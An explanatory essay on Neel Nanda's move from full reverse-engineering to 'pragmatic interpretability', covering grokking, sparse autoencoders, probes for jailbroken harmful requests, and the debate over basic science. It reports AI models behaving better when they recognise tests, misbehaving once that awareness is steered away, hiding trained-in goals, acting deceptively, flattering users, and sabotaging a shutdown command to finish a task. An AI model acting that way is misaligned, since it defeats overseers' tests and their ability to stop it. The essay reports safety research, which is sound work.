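# Neel Nanda's advice to choose interpretability projects for their relevance to AGI safety

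## How Nanda came to doubt full reverse-engineering, 2022 to mid-2025

Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and mentors new AI safety researchers through the MATS programme. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain an AI model's behaviour from the numbers inside it. Its most ambitious goal is full reverse-engineering, which means understanding nearly everything a network computes. Nanda pursued that goal for several years. During 2025 he and his team gave it up and began advising other researchers to choose projects for their relevance to the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

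After graduating from Cambridge, Nanda did several research internships and then joined the AI company Anthropic, where he worked with Chris Olah. Olah's earlier studies of image models had persuaded Nanda that people might be able to understand neural networks. Nanda left Anthropic to do independent research, and was about to join DeepMind when AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research, released a long interview with him.

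### What interpretability researchers look at

Training produces a language model's behaviour by adjusting billions of numbers, the *weights*, a little at a time until the outputs fit the data. When the model runs, it combines those weights with the input in simple arithmetic, layer after layer, and the intermediate results are its *activations*. Anyone with access to the model can read all these numbers, but they are hard to interpret because they come without labels.

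A *feature* is a property of the input that the network computes and passes on, such as "this word is a verb". A *circuit* is the part of the network that computes one feature from others. In a talk for newcomers, *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda gave the example of an image model in which neurons that detect car parts, such as windows and wheels, feed a neuron that detects whole cars.

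Many neurons in image models seemed to represent one feature each, but in language models the match between neurons and features is much worse. The usual explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis (still under test in 2026) that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. Under this hypothesis, a feature is a direction, meaning a pattern of activity spread over many neurons. Different features share neurons, which causes some interference between them.

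Two simple tools rely on directions. To make a *probe*, a researcher collects activations from labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless prompts, and fits a small classifier to tell them apart. A *steering vector* is a direction that the researcher adds to or subtracts from the activations while the model runs, to change its behaviour.

### A network that adds by rotating

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, described the goal as a complete specification of a network's computation, potentially as explicit as pseudocode. Nanda, Chan and colleagues had more or less achieved this for one very small network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), but no one had come near it for a large language model.

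Their network was a one-layer transformer, a simplified version of the architecture used in language models. Its task was addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers between 0 and 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got every training pair right but failed on most of the others. After around 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get the unseen pairs right too. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*, and Nanda wanted to know what had changed inside the network.

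He found that the network places each number on a circle, like the hours on a 113-hour clock, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. A full turn leads back to the starting point, so the network doesn't need a separate step to subtract 113. It uses several such circles, each with its own frequency *k*, and on each circle the number *a* sits at *ak*/113 of a turn.

For 100 + 50, the right answer is 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. At frequency 14, the number 100 lands 44/113 of the way round the circle, ignoring whole turns, and 50 lands 22/113 of the way round. Together they make 66/113, which is the position of 37. For each possible answer *c*, the network computes cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), where *w* is 2π*k*/113 and *k* is the frequency. This score reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* sits at the summed angle. But the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, so the network adds up the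 scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, 37 scores 5 and 45 scores about 1.4.

The network stores the sines and cosines of the angles, not the angles themselves. Its middle layers combine these using the standard trigonometric identity cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* and the matching one for sines.

The evidence for this account is unusually strong. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Of its 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network perform much worse, while removing everything except those five cut its error by 70%.

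Because they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could also track how it formed. At each stage of training, they measured how well the network performed with only the five frequencies and how well it performed without them. The rotation method developed for about 8,000 passes while accuracy on unseen pairs stayed flat. Accuracy then jumped suddenly as the network lost its memorised answers.

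This result understandably encouraged people to try the same thing on bigger models. But the analysis took a great deal of manual work on one artificial task, and the paper acknowledged that larger networks would probably need automated methods. On AXRP, Nanda also accepted the criticism that the team had needed the finished circuit before it could build its measures, and that the measures gave no threshold for predicting when a jump would come. In November 2026, another review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still named grokking as the setting where researchers had demonstrated such measures most completely, which suggests that this use of the method has not spread far beyond small networks.

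### Fun, safety and the choice of problems

Nanda's early case for interpretability rested on both safety and curiosity, and he was open about the curiosity. While at Anthropic he wrote *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022), which listed, by his count, 19 arguments for how the work might reduce existential risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity or its future. Interpretability might speed up other safety research by showing why a model misbehaves, let a company check a finished model for deception before releasing it, or give regulators something to test for. In one entry, he asked whether the field needed a theory of impact at all, since it was hard to imagine understanding these systems being no help.

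A small discussion group rated the arguments and put the first one highest. Nanda was keener than the others on auditing finished models. He reasoned that training gives a model feedback on its outputs but not on its internal representations, so a model whose outputs hide its deception perfectly might still be easy to catch by examining its internals. For the same reason, he was wary of using interpretability tools during training, where the pressure to score well could make the tools unreliable.

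Nanda said on AXRP that the work was "just really fun" and that this carried quite a lot of weight for him. He thought that checking whether a particular system was safe mattered more for reducing risk than solving general puzzles about deep learning. He wasn't sure that solving those puzzles was good for safety on balance, because the answers might also help companies build stronger models. Yet he warned in the same answer that being too goal-directed in basic science can be a mistake. He wanted the field to have at least 20 well-understood circuits in real language models, up from the three it had then.

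His guidance to newcomers leaned further towards enjoyment. The talk on open problems was partly an advertisement for a sequence of 200 of them. In the sequence, he starred the problems he found exciting and told readers that their own excitement about a problem was a good sign they should try it. Induction heads are circuits that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. He first called them "intrinsically cool" and then offered a stronger reason to care about them. A newcomer who followed his guidance therefore had a safety argument for the field as a whole, but chose a particular problem by taste and by how easy it looked to start.

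Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught AI safety courses and had sent many students into interpretability, thought the safety argument for it was weak. In *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability*, Segerie (2023) criticised nearly every item on the longlist. His broadest objection was that almost anything people want to do with interpretability is probably easier without it. Researchers, for instance, noticed grokking from test scores before they looked inside the model. He also did not think that listing every feature in a model would reveal danger. A feature that responds to guns may belong to a model that is just good at recognising guns, and the abilities that worry people, like hacking or manipulation, come from many harmless parts working together. A model might also have no deceptive plan to find until it had an opportunity to use one.

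He also worried about how much talent was going into interpretability. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, a training programme for safety researchers, were on interpretability. An ARENA instructor replied that the projects were meant to build engineering skill, so they were little indication of the careers participants would pursue.

A commenter under *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* gave a more fundamental reply, that breakthroughs open up uses nobody can foresee and that Galileo could not have justified astronomy by its practical applications. The commenter thought safety researchers reason backwards from desired outcomes too much, though he agreed that too many juniors were probably choosing interpretability. Segerie answered that the Galileo argument could be used to defend any line of research. That seems right up to a point, because an argument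 that applies equally well to every project cannot help anyone choose between them. Nanda sided with the defenders. In a later comment on his longlist, he wrote that he went back and forth on whether to think about impact day to day or just do good science, and that he preferred keeping several theories of impact in mind to working backwards from a single fragile one.

Segerie later became more hopeful about interpretability, mainly because of a new technique, the sparse autoencoder. Nanda's team had also bet on it.

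### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network meant to undo superposition. It converts a model's activations at some layer into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, nearly all of which are zero at any moment. In one set of the team's experiments, the list had about 131,000 entries. The SAE then rebuilds the original activations by adding together the directions that belong to the active latents. Researchers hope each latent will have one meaning that a person can recognise.

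Training an SAE balances *reconstruction error*, which is how far the rebuilt activations fall from the originals, against *sparsity*, which is how few latents are active at once. A common sparsity penalty counts the active latents. Allowing more of them makes reconstruction easier but the description longer, so researchers usually compared SAEs by their error at a given level of sparsity. According to *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (Nanda, 2024), the team's two main goals that spring were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them.

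Neither number measures whether the latents match the concepts the model uses, and no list of true concepts exists to check them against. For example, the count penalty controls only the average rate at which latents fire, so an SAE can satisfy it with some latents that fire on more than a tenth of all words and often mean nothing recognisable. The team largely got rid of these latents by changing the penalty. The new SAEs scored slightly worse on the standard comparison, even though their latents were, if anything, easier to interpret. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* raised a similar doubt, that better reconstruction may be a poor guide to how well SAEs do on tasks people care about.

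### The test of March 2025

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and six colleagues on the DeepMind team, with Nanda as last author, reported the results of testing SAEs on a practical task. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals, SAEs should already make possible something that was hard to do without them.

The task was to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, when the user had disguised them with a *jailbreak*, a piece of text designed to get past the model's refusals. The researchers trained their detectors on 4,046 examples, some with jailbreaks, and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets with new jailbreaks. They also added harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat an alarming text in capital letters. They expected SAEs to do well because a detector limited to a few meaningful latents should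 pick up the concept of harm and ignore coincidental patterns in the training data.

The baseline, a linear probe on the model's raw activations, had an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, where 1 means that every harmful prompt ranks above every harmless one and 0.5 is guessing. A probe limited to a single SAE latent could not fit the training data. A probe with about 20 latents fit the training data and handled new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. Even a full linear probe lost 0.04 to 0.05 on the unfamiliar set when it used the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, so the SAEs were discarding useful information.

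One task cannot settle whether a technique is useful, and Smith and colleagues admitted that they no longer knew whether even a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe on this one. "Harmful intent" may be a vague mix of many concepts. The comparison also slightly favored the probe, because the team had first used SAEs to clean the data. They had found that one latent separated the two classes well because it responded to question marks, and all the questions were in the harmless set.

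An accumulation of similar results persuaded the team. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which Nanda co-wrote, found that simple methods could match SAEs even at spotting flaws in datasets, the one task SAEs had done well at in the DeepMind test. Other groups had reported disappointing results from using SAEs to steer models or remove knowledge from them. The team argued that if SAEs were the leap forward many had hoped for, convincing wins should not be so hard to find.

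So the team put less work into fundamental SAE research and turned to other subjects, including models deliberately trained to deceive and models that reason at length before answering. It still considered SAEs useful for exploring a puzzling behaviour when the researcher doesn't yet know what to look for. A probe can't do this because it needs labelled examples of its target. The team recommended that anyone who continued fundamental SAE research study why SAEs fail on real tasks and spend much less effort on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction.

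### From a small chance of a huge benefit to a good chance of a medium one

By May 2025, Nanda's doubts extended beyond a single tool. In his essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025), he argued against the claim that interpretability offers a path to highly reliable safeguards, a position he said he had once held. He now saw interpretability as one layer of defence among several.

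He explained the change at length in a July interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and runs a podcast. He said that when he entered the field, he had thought full understanding was unlikely but valuable enough to be worth attempting. He still thought the attempt had been right, but said it hadn't worked out very well.

Part of the reason is that models do many things at once. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, a model looks up the fact, but it may also lean towards "basketball" because the word "Jordan" is there or because basketball is a common sport. A full explanation would have to cover every such influence. The directions researchers find are also approximate. Nanda had worked with a MATS scholar, Andy Arditi, on a paper showing that a single direction governs whether a model refuses a request, and he now described what researchers find in such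 cases as the true direction plus some noise. That is accurate enough to predict a refusal, but not for work that needs great precision. Researchers can also easily fool themselves. Later work had shown that one of Nanda's own papers, on how small networks learn another mathematical task, got some things wrong even though its evidence had looked very good.

These gaps prevent researchers from using reverse-engineering to certify that a model is not deceptive. A researcher would have to understand so much of the model that the remainder could not hide a deception, and Nanda no longer expected anyone to understand that much. He didn't think any other method would provide that guarantee either.

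Much of what he wanted for safety does not need full reverse-engineering. He called himself a convert to probes, which are cheap enough to run on every request a company serves. The jailbreaks in the team's test had stopped the model from refusing, but it still internally represented the request as harmful, and the probe could detect this. He added that nobody had yet seriously tried to fool such probes in real use, so it was unknown how well they would withstand determined attackers. SAEs had also been useful in a contest at Anthropic to find a goal that researchers had secretly trained into a model. A team using them won, and its one member in New York finished before the colleagues on the Pacific coast started work.

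Nanda summed up the change as a move from "a low chance this is an incredibly big deal" to "a high chance this is a medium big deal". He did not want the field to shrink, but the kind of evidence that impressed him had changed. He said that if a method lets one team find a model's hidden goal faster than teams without it, he doesn't mind that it misses some nuance.

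## The advice on choosing projects, August to December 2025

In August 2025, Nanda invited applications to work with him through MATS and told applicants that his interests had changed. He was now "fairly pessimistic" about completely reverse-engineering models. He preferred what he calls model biology, the study of a model's high-level traits, and applied interpretability, the use of interpretability methods for something useful, with rigorous checks that they help. He was still interested in basic science but held it to a higher standard. He had no favourite technique and suggested starting with the obvious approach.

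Applicants spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem they choose, then send Nanda a write-up. About 32 of them do five weeks of paid online work, ending with a two-week research sprint in pairs. Nanda then takes about eight people for 12 weeks in person, based largely on the sprint. He said that his ideal application would teach him something new, and that he looked for scepticism, pragmatism and good taste in problems. He had earlier told newcomers that excitement about a problem was a good enough reason to try it.

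According to the MATS page *Neel Nanda*, his pessimism dates from mid-2024, and he now does less basic science himself. He identifies what stands between the present and where people want to be by the time of AGI, then works on the parts that researchers can study on today's models.

### From a theory of change to a task

On 1 December 2025, Nanda and seven colleagues published a full procedure, which they call pragmatic interpretability, for choosing projects relevant to AGI safety. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains how to choose and check a project. A companion post, *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?*, covers the problems the team thinks are promising.

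A researcher begins with a *theory of change*, a step-by-step account of how the research would help AGI go well. For example, developers will need to find out whether future models are aligned, meaning that they behave as their developers intend. One obstacle is that a model may recognise that it is being tested (*evaluation awareness*) and behave better than it otherwise would. Stopping models from acting differently when tested could then be the project's *North Star*, the team's term for an intermediate goal that would bring us closer to being ready for AGI.

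Nobody can experiment on future models, so the researcher also needs a *proxy task*, an objective test on today's models that shows whether the work is moving towards the North Star. Here the task might be to stop a current model from behaving differently when it recognises a test.

The researcher judges a proxy task by asking whether success at it would convince them that they had made progress on the North Star. If it wouldn't, they need another task. Even a good task can mislead people who optimise for it too hard. The team's example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would score very well on a benchmark of such admissions but miss a model that deceives strategically. The team therefore tells researchers to keep looking for ways that someone could do well on the proxy without making progress towards the goal, to test on different data,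 and to replace the task if it stops tracking the goal.

A proxy task can be a benchmark, but if a project aims to explain something, the task can also be a prediction that might turn out false. For instance, if a single direction governs refusal, removing that direction should make a model comply with harmful requests.

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the two posts, Nanda (2025) described choosing a project as applying a series of filters. He starts with everything that might help AGI go well, then narrows it to what is on the critical path, then to what interpretability researchers are especially well placed to do, and finally to what they can study on today's models. The team judges comparative advantage by people's skills and not only their usual subject, so more projects pass this filter than one might expect. Interpretability researchers know how to manipulate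 activations, investigate one strange behaviour in depth, and weigh rival explanations when nobody knows the right answer, and a project can use these skills without explaining much about a network.

The companion post's theories of change can all work with partial understanding. The team thinks interpretability is good at producing qualitative insights but bad at being complete or precise. One theory concerns a model that has done something harmful, such as putting a security flaw into important monitoring code. Developers would need to know whether it was scheming or just confused, and gathering evidence about one incident is much easier than proving a model safe in general. Another is to help other areas of safety where their methods are weak, for example when models can recognise that they are being tested. A third is to get useful work out of models that might be misaligned while preventing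 serious harm, for instance by using probes as monitors that take little compute. The team also sees promise in using a model's internals to influence what it learns in training.

One MATS project that Nanda's team supervised was of this last kind. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang wanted to control what a model learns when its training data contains a misleading cue that nobody can realistically remove. Their proxy task was to train a model on data in which every example contained the cue, and to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. After several methods failed, they succeeded by removing the activations for the unwanted concept during training. Because they had fixed the task in advance, they could tell that the earlier methods had failed.

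The last part of the procedure is *method minimalism*, which means trying the simplest method first and adding complexity only when it fails. The team suggests spending a few days on prompting, steering, probing and reading the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. This applies even to a researcher who chose a problem because it seemed to require a special technique, since it may not. The team welcomes complicated methods, including those that come out of ambitious reverse-engineering, if the simple ones have failed and the complicated ones do better on the task.

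### Choosing between two SAE projects

Suppose a researcher who knows SAEs well is choosing between designing an SAE with lower reconstruction error and using SAEs to find a goal that someone has hidden in a model.

The first project aims to reduce an error, and many people did reduce it in 2024. But zero error, while wonderful, is very unlikely, and nobody knows what a smaller error would show about what SAEs can do. The team sees no clear North Star behind this measure and thinks it learned little in the first half of 2024, when this was its main measure of progress.

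The second project aims to catch an AI that is scheming against people. Its North Star is to identify hidden goals in powerful future systems. The proxy task is an *auditing game*, like the hidden-goal contest that Marks and colleagues ran at Anthropic. Success would be some evidence of progress, because the auditors must discover something about the model that they haven't been told. SAEs also suit such an open-ended search.

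So the second project is the better choice by the team's criteria, though the game is an imperfect proxy. Google DeepMind's team points out that the auditors had access to a dataset containing a small fraction of obviously suspicious documents, which had been used to instil the goal. Some of the winning approaches amounted to sophisticated text search. A real scheming model might come with no such documents, and the team thinks it "highly unclear" that those approaches would work on it. A researcher who took up the idea would do better to withhold the documents, and would also have to compare the SAE with simpler methods. Plenty of people already work in this area.

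### Following curiosity with a deadline

Some projects can start without a proxy task. Nanda and his team think curiosity is a powerful source of research ideas, but that people easily get absorbed in interesting but unimportant problems. Their rules for exploratory projects let researchers explore freely for a while, then require some evidence of progress.

The team advises researchers to begin in a *robustly useful setting*, an area that looks valuable under several theories of change. Its leading example is reasoning models, because most existing tools study the computation behind a single token. A model with about 50 layers can perform roughly 100 sequential steps while producing one token, but about 100,000 over a chain of thought of 1,000 tokens, with random sampling between tokens. Studying this longer computation requires new ideas, which might help with many safety problems. Real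 cases of deception by deployed models are another such setting.

The list leaves out toy models, tiny language models like GPT-2 Small, and models that researchers deliberately train to have some trait. These are so far from the most capable models that a researcher can easily spend months on quirks found nowhere else. The team still accepts such projects if they have a convincing North Star and proxy task from the start. The auditing game meets this condition, even though its model is artificial. A study like Nanda's own work on modular addition would be harder to justify today.

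Once the project is under way, the researcher sets a deadline. The team aims for two weeks, which it admits is aggressive, and allows more time where experiments are slow. Every few days the researcher should stop and ask what the big idea is. At the deadline, the researcher looks for a task to validate the finding, and may invent one to fit it. If they can't find one, they should drop the thread or try another approach to the same problem. They can extend the deadline, but only once and by a fixed amount.

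The validation has to involve more than interpretability's own concepts. For example, the team considers it weaker evidence to show that an SAE latent affects the output and seems to represent evaluation awareness than to show that a vector made from test-related prompts changes how often a model resorts to blackmail.

The team illustrates these rules with a MATS project by Javier Ferrando and Oscar Obeso, who were using SAEs to study why models make things up. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked two of Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Then they measured how often each SAE latent was active on known and unknown names. One latent was active on familiar names of all four kinds, such as LeBron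 James and *12 Angry Men*. Another was active on unfamiliar ones, such as the made-up player Wilson Brown and the made-up film *20 Angry Men*.

This suggested that the models represent whether they know about something. To test this, the researchers asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the latent for unknown names, the model declined to answer nearly all of the questions. When they removed that latent's direction from the model's weights, it declined much less often. Strengthening the latent for known names only slightly affected how often the model declined, though in one example it led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

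The researchers chose refusal as a proxy task after the discovery. On its own it would be a poor proxy, because there are many ways to find a vector that interferes with a model's saying "I don't know". The team found the result persuasive because the search for the latents had nothing to do with refusals. It valued the project more as evidence that SAEs can find things nobody was looking for than for what it revealed about hallucination in models that will soon be obsolete. The team finished the project a year before publishing its rules, so the project illustrates the rules but doesn't test them.

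The team often recommends that people early in their careers mix the two kinds of project by picking a provisional proxy task, exploring for a few days and then reconsidering the task. The team did this with transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro. It looked for strange behaviour and found, among other things, the line "My trust in reality is fading". The team reported that this work had been much less productive before it had a North Star in mind.

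### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

The main post opens with an Anthropic study in which a simple method exposed a problem with a safety test. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the report released with the model, describes the study. Anthropic gave the model 100 artificial scenarios meant to elicit misbehavior, such as deleting files that would incriminate it. The model misbehaved in none of them, but in more than 80% it wrote that the situation looked like a test.

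To learn how the model would act without that suspicion, the researchers made steering vectors from pairs of prompts, such as one stating that the AI is being tested and one stating that it is talking with a user. The difference between the model's activations on the two prompts gives a direction for "being tested", which they subtracted while the model worked through the scenarios. They also tried ten SAE features related to fiction, fakery and similar concepts.

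Every vector made the model mention testing less often. Some also made it misbehave, in at most 8–9% of scenarios, but most gave rates of 1–5% or zero. Ten random SAE features of the same strength as the chosen ones produced no misbehaviour, which is evidence against the idea that any strong disturbance would cause it.

Nanda's team summarises this by saying that steering revealed misalignment at a rate of roughly 8%, which is the highest figure from a range of vectors on one set of scenarios. On a test of research sabotage with 50 prompts, misbehaviour rose from zero to one or a few cases, and on a test involving financial crime it stayed at zero. Anthropic could not rule out that some vectors represented ethical behaviour to a small degree as well as evaluation awareness, in which case subtracting them would directly make the model behave worse. Steering might also have impaired the model's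 reasoning. Even under steering, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved no more than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which had a rate of about 11% on the main scenarios. The study is good evidence that the original 0% was partly due to evaluation awareness, but it doesn't establish the model's true rate of misbehaviour.

It is also weaker support for method minimalism than the team suggests. The team says the best method was a vector from a single pair of prompts, and in his talk Nanda dismissed the more ambitious interpretability work as useless for this purpose. But Anthropic used different scales of strength for the SAE features and the prompt-pair vectors, so the comparison was not fair. In a separate set of 50 automated audits, one SAE feature and one prompt-pair vector each increased several kinds of worrying behaviour. The simple method clearly worked and took far fewer resources than training an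 SAE, but the SAE features also worked.

Evaluation awareness has since become more common. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested, although this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the shutdown command

Nanda's team had investigated a case that didn't require looking inside the model. The AI safety group Palisade Research had found that some models sabotage a shutdown command to finish a task, which raised the worry that they wanted to survive. The team recreated the situation for Gemini 2.5 Pro in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. The model had to request maths problems one at a time and submit all its answers at the end. On its third request, it received a warning that the next request would shut it down before it could submit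 any answers.

The team counted the model as compliant only if it made the next request immediately. It ran 1,000 episodes with each of four sets of instructions:

| What the instructions included | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown | 7% |
| A warning that shutdown might come and the model must allow it | 84% |
| A statement that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
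| The same, plus notice that the model would be wiped and replaced | 100% |

The strict measure also counted harmless actions, such as saving work, as failures to comply, so the 7% doesn't mean that the model resisted in the other 93% of episodes. The team got the idea for the third version by reading the chain of thought. Whenever the model failed to comply despite the warning, it had written that it needed to finish the task or at least avoid losing its progress. The new instructions also removed resistance in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini over 500 episodes. All three models complied every time when the shutdown came after they had submitted their answers.

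The team concluded that conflicting instructions explained the behaviour better than a drive to survive, but didn't rule out such a drive. The model often speculated that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle, so its behaviour in this setting is a poor guide to what it would do if the threat seemed real. Palisade had found that some resistance remained with its own clearer prompts, and it later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models, which specialise in programming, occasionally resisted even with the DeepMind team's wording. The DeepMind team couldn't examine those models, but guessed that they treat a shutdown script as another coding puzzle.

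A commenter on the study objected that safety researchers have long feared models would resist shutdown in order to finish a task. The commenter argued that a model with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being turned off, and that clear instructions may only outweigh that reason for now. One of the investigators replied that protecting a current task is different from having learned in training to preserve oneself in general, and that the experiment gave no evidence of general self-preservation. Both may be right. The investigators could explain Gemini's behavior by reading its chain of thought and changing the prompt, but these methods can't show whether the same reasoning will get stronger as developers train models on longer tasks.

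### What the advice assumes

Google DeepMind's team bases its approach on the premises that the main priority is to make AGI go well and that the work should pay off within about ten years. The team believes that either premise is enough to justify part of the approach.

Someone who cares more about scientific understanding than about AGI has less use for theories of change and North Stars. They could reasonably study a toy model because it is the clearest example of a phenomenon. The team would still want them to test their conclusions on an objective task, since they could fool themselves about a toy model as easily as about a large one. The case for trying simple methods first also has little to do with AGI.

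The ten-year limit affects only part of the advice. Nanda and his team are uncertain when AGI will arrive, but they think two to five years is likely enough to give extra weight to work that would be useful by then. A researcher who is confident that AGI is much further off can choose problems that take longer. The team would give the same advice about feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, because they think long-term progress usually comes through shorter steps that people can check.

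## The case for basic science and the replies to it, December 2025

Defenders of basic science, or research to understand neural networks without a stated application, replied to Nanda's team within days. Their replies tended to combine three claims: that understanding is worth having for its own sake, that nobody can plan a breakthrough, and that only full understanding will protect people once partial methods fail. A reader can accept any one of these claims without accepting the others. The debate was fairly friendly. David Bau, one of the defenders, had commented on a draft of the team's post, and Nanda commented on a draft of another defender's reply.

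### Understanding for its own sake

Bau, who runs an interpretability lab at Northeastern University, responded to the team's post in a short talk at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. In the written version, *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025), he divides his lab's research goals into three kinds. The adversarial goal is to detect when a model's output differs from what it represents internally, and he expects the pragmatic turn to produce more of this work. The second goal, which he calls empowerment, is to help people keep understanding the world as AI becomes more capable, for example by teaching them things that AIs have learned and no human knew. The scientific goal is to find out what thinking, belief and meaning are. He defended the scientific goal in his talk, although he considers empowerment the most important and thinks researchers do too little work on it.

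Bau's main example is Galileo. Bau compares pragmatic interpretability to the spectacles that glassmakers in Murano, near Venice, were making by 1600. In 1609 Galileo ground Murano glass into lenses and built a telescope that magnified twenty times. He used it to show the Venetian Senate ships fifty miles away, and the senators saw its military potential and doubled his salary. Then he pointed it at the sky, where there was nothing of practical use to find, and saw the moons of Jupiter. Bau treats the moons as the first direct evidence for Copernicus's proposal that the Earth goes round the Sun.

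Bau thinks AI has put researchers in a similar position. Humans used to be the only clear example of rational thought, so it was hard to separate thinking in general from human thinking. He regards AI as a second example, one that researchers can examine down to every neuron and every moment of learning.

A reader named Davi objected that Galileo was not idly curious, since he had long wrestled with the deepest scientific questions of his time and looked at the sky because he hoped it would help answer them. Bau agreed, rewrote a paragraph of the essay and added that some questions are more important than others. This brings him closer to Nanda's team, which also wants curiosity to start somewhere promising. But Bau thinks a question about the nature of thought is important in itself, while the team wants to know how an answer would help AGI go well.

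The team addresses its advice mainly to people whose priority is AGI safety, so the advice doesn't refute Bau. For people who also care about scientific beauty, the team points out that some safety problems are satisfying puzzles, such as why Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 is sometimes deceptive. Bau's empowerment goal may also fit the team's framework. AGI has arguably not gone well if it leaves people unable to understand the world, and a researcher could write a theory of change for preventing that.

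### Breakthroughs that nobody planned

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, raised a different objection in a comment under Google DeepMind's post. He was sceptical of choosing research by its theory of change, by comparative advantage or by whether it will pay off within ten years, and expected this kind of reasoning to steer people away from important science. In what he called a provocative version of the claim, he said that a theory of change is nearly impossible to identify in advance for the most important breakthroughs, and gave Newton and Darwin as examples. His objection, unlike Bau's, should matter even to someone who cares only about AGI safety.

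Christopher Potts of Stanford had made a related case in August, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025). He pointed out that people considered number theory irrelevant until modern encryption, and once mocked neural networks. He wanted the field to do more deep theory and to diversify away from AI safety. Yet he shared some of Nanda's disappointment, because he could not name a success story for interpretability in safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter users to an extreme degree, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, OpenAI fixed the problem without finding any circuit responsible.

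Lists of vindicated fields leave out the ones that stayed obscure. Nobody in the debate estimated how often curiosity-driven research produces useful results compared with planned research. People disagree even about the most familiar case, that of Chris Olah, whose studies of image models helped draw Nanda into the field. In an earlier exchange included in *All of Richard_Ngo's Comments + Replies*, Ngo said Olah had done more than almost anyone else to benefit alignment, while Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, considered Olah's work approximately irrelevant to it.

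Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied to Ngo's comment on the team's post. He said that the vast majority of progress in the world is incremental, so anyone who thinks incremental work can succeed should generally lean towards it. He said several kinds of work, including monitoring a model's chain of thought and interpreting reasoning models, could prevent a catastrophe, though people might not know in advance that they had succeeded.

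Both men could be right about how progress happens, since most of it may be incremental while the largest advances are unplanned. Ngo then said he was worried about the kind of research people choose, and wanted more science that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence. Pragmatic interpretability seemed to him to aim at engineering, meaning work that makes models safer without such insight. He feared that in practice it would mostly help persuade politicians and company leaders. His example was the goal of stopping models from acting differently when tested, which is the team's own example of a North Star. Shah noted that engineering in this sense includes much of what most people call science.

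Ngo and Shah ended up disagreeing about whether incremental safety work does any good on balance. Ngo was unsure, and thought that mechanistic interpretability and theoretical research on the nature of agents were almost the only parts of AI safety that seemed reliably good. Shah thought incremental work substantially reduces the overall risk. He also found Ngo's view hard to reconcile with Ngo's estimate that the chance of an AI catastrophe is below 50%. Shah argued that if the outcome could go either way, there should be many modest improvements that make a good one more likely. That is a good reason not to dismiss incremental work, but it doesn't settle how many people should do other kinds of work.

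Another commenter doubted that curiosity was safe to encourage, because it had been the main driver of AI progress until perhaps the last few years and so had helped create the risks that safety researchers now worry about. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had tried to understand cognition, and that the field put this aside when it turned to scaling up deep learning in pursuit of measurable results. He admitted that such explanations are easy to construct after the fact.

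Potts unintentionally gives the commenter some support. He lists discoveries that led to better AI models as evidence that interpretability is useful. One of them is induction heads, the circuits that Nanda once called intrinsically cool. These discoveries are successes for basic science but not obviously for safety, and Nanda had worried about this in 2023.

### Full understanding as a safeguard

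Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, argued that full reverse-engineering is worth attempting because it could improve safety. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025), which gives his personal views, he compares it to a debugger. A programmer can look for a fault by printing a few values at a time, but each experiment gives only a little information, which may be misleading. A debugger lets the programmer pause the program and inspect its internal state, which often exposes several wrong assumptions at once. Gao thinks understanding a model's mechanisms would help in the same way when its behaviour fits more than one explanation, for instance when developers suspect it of scheming.

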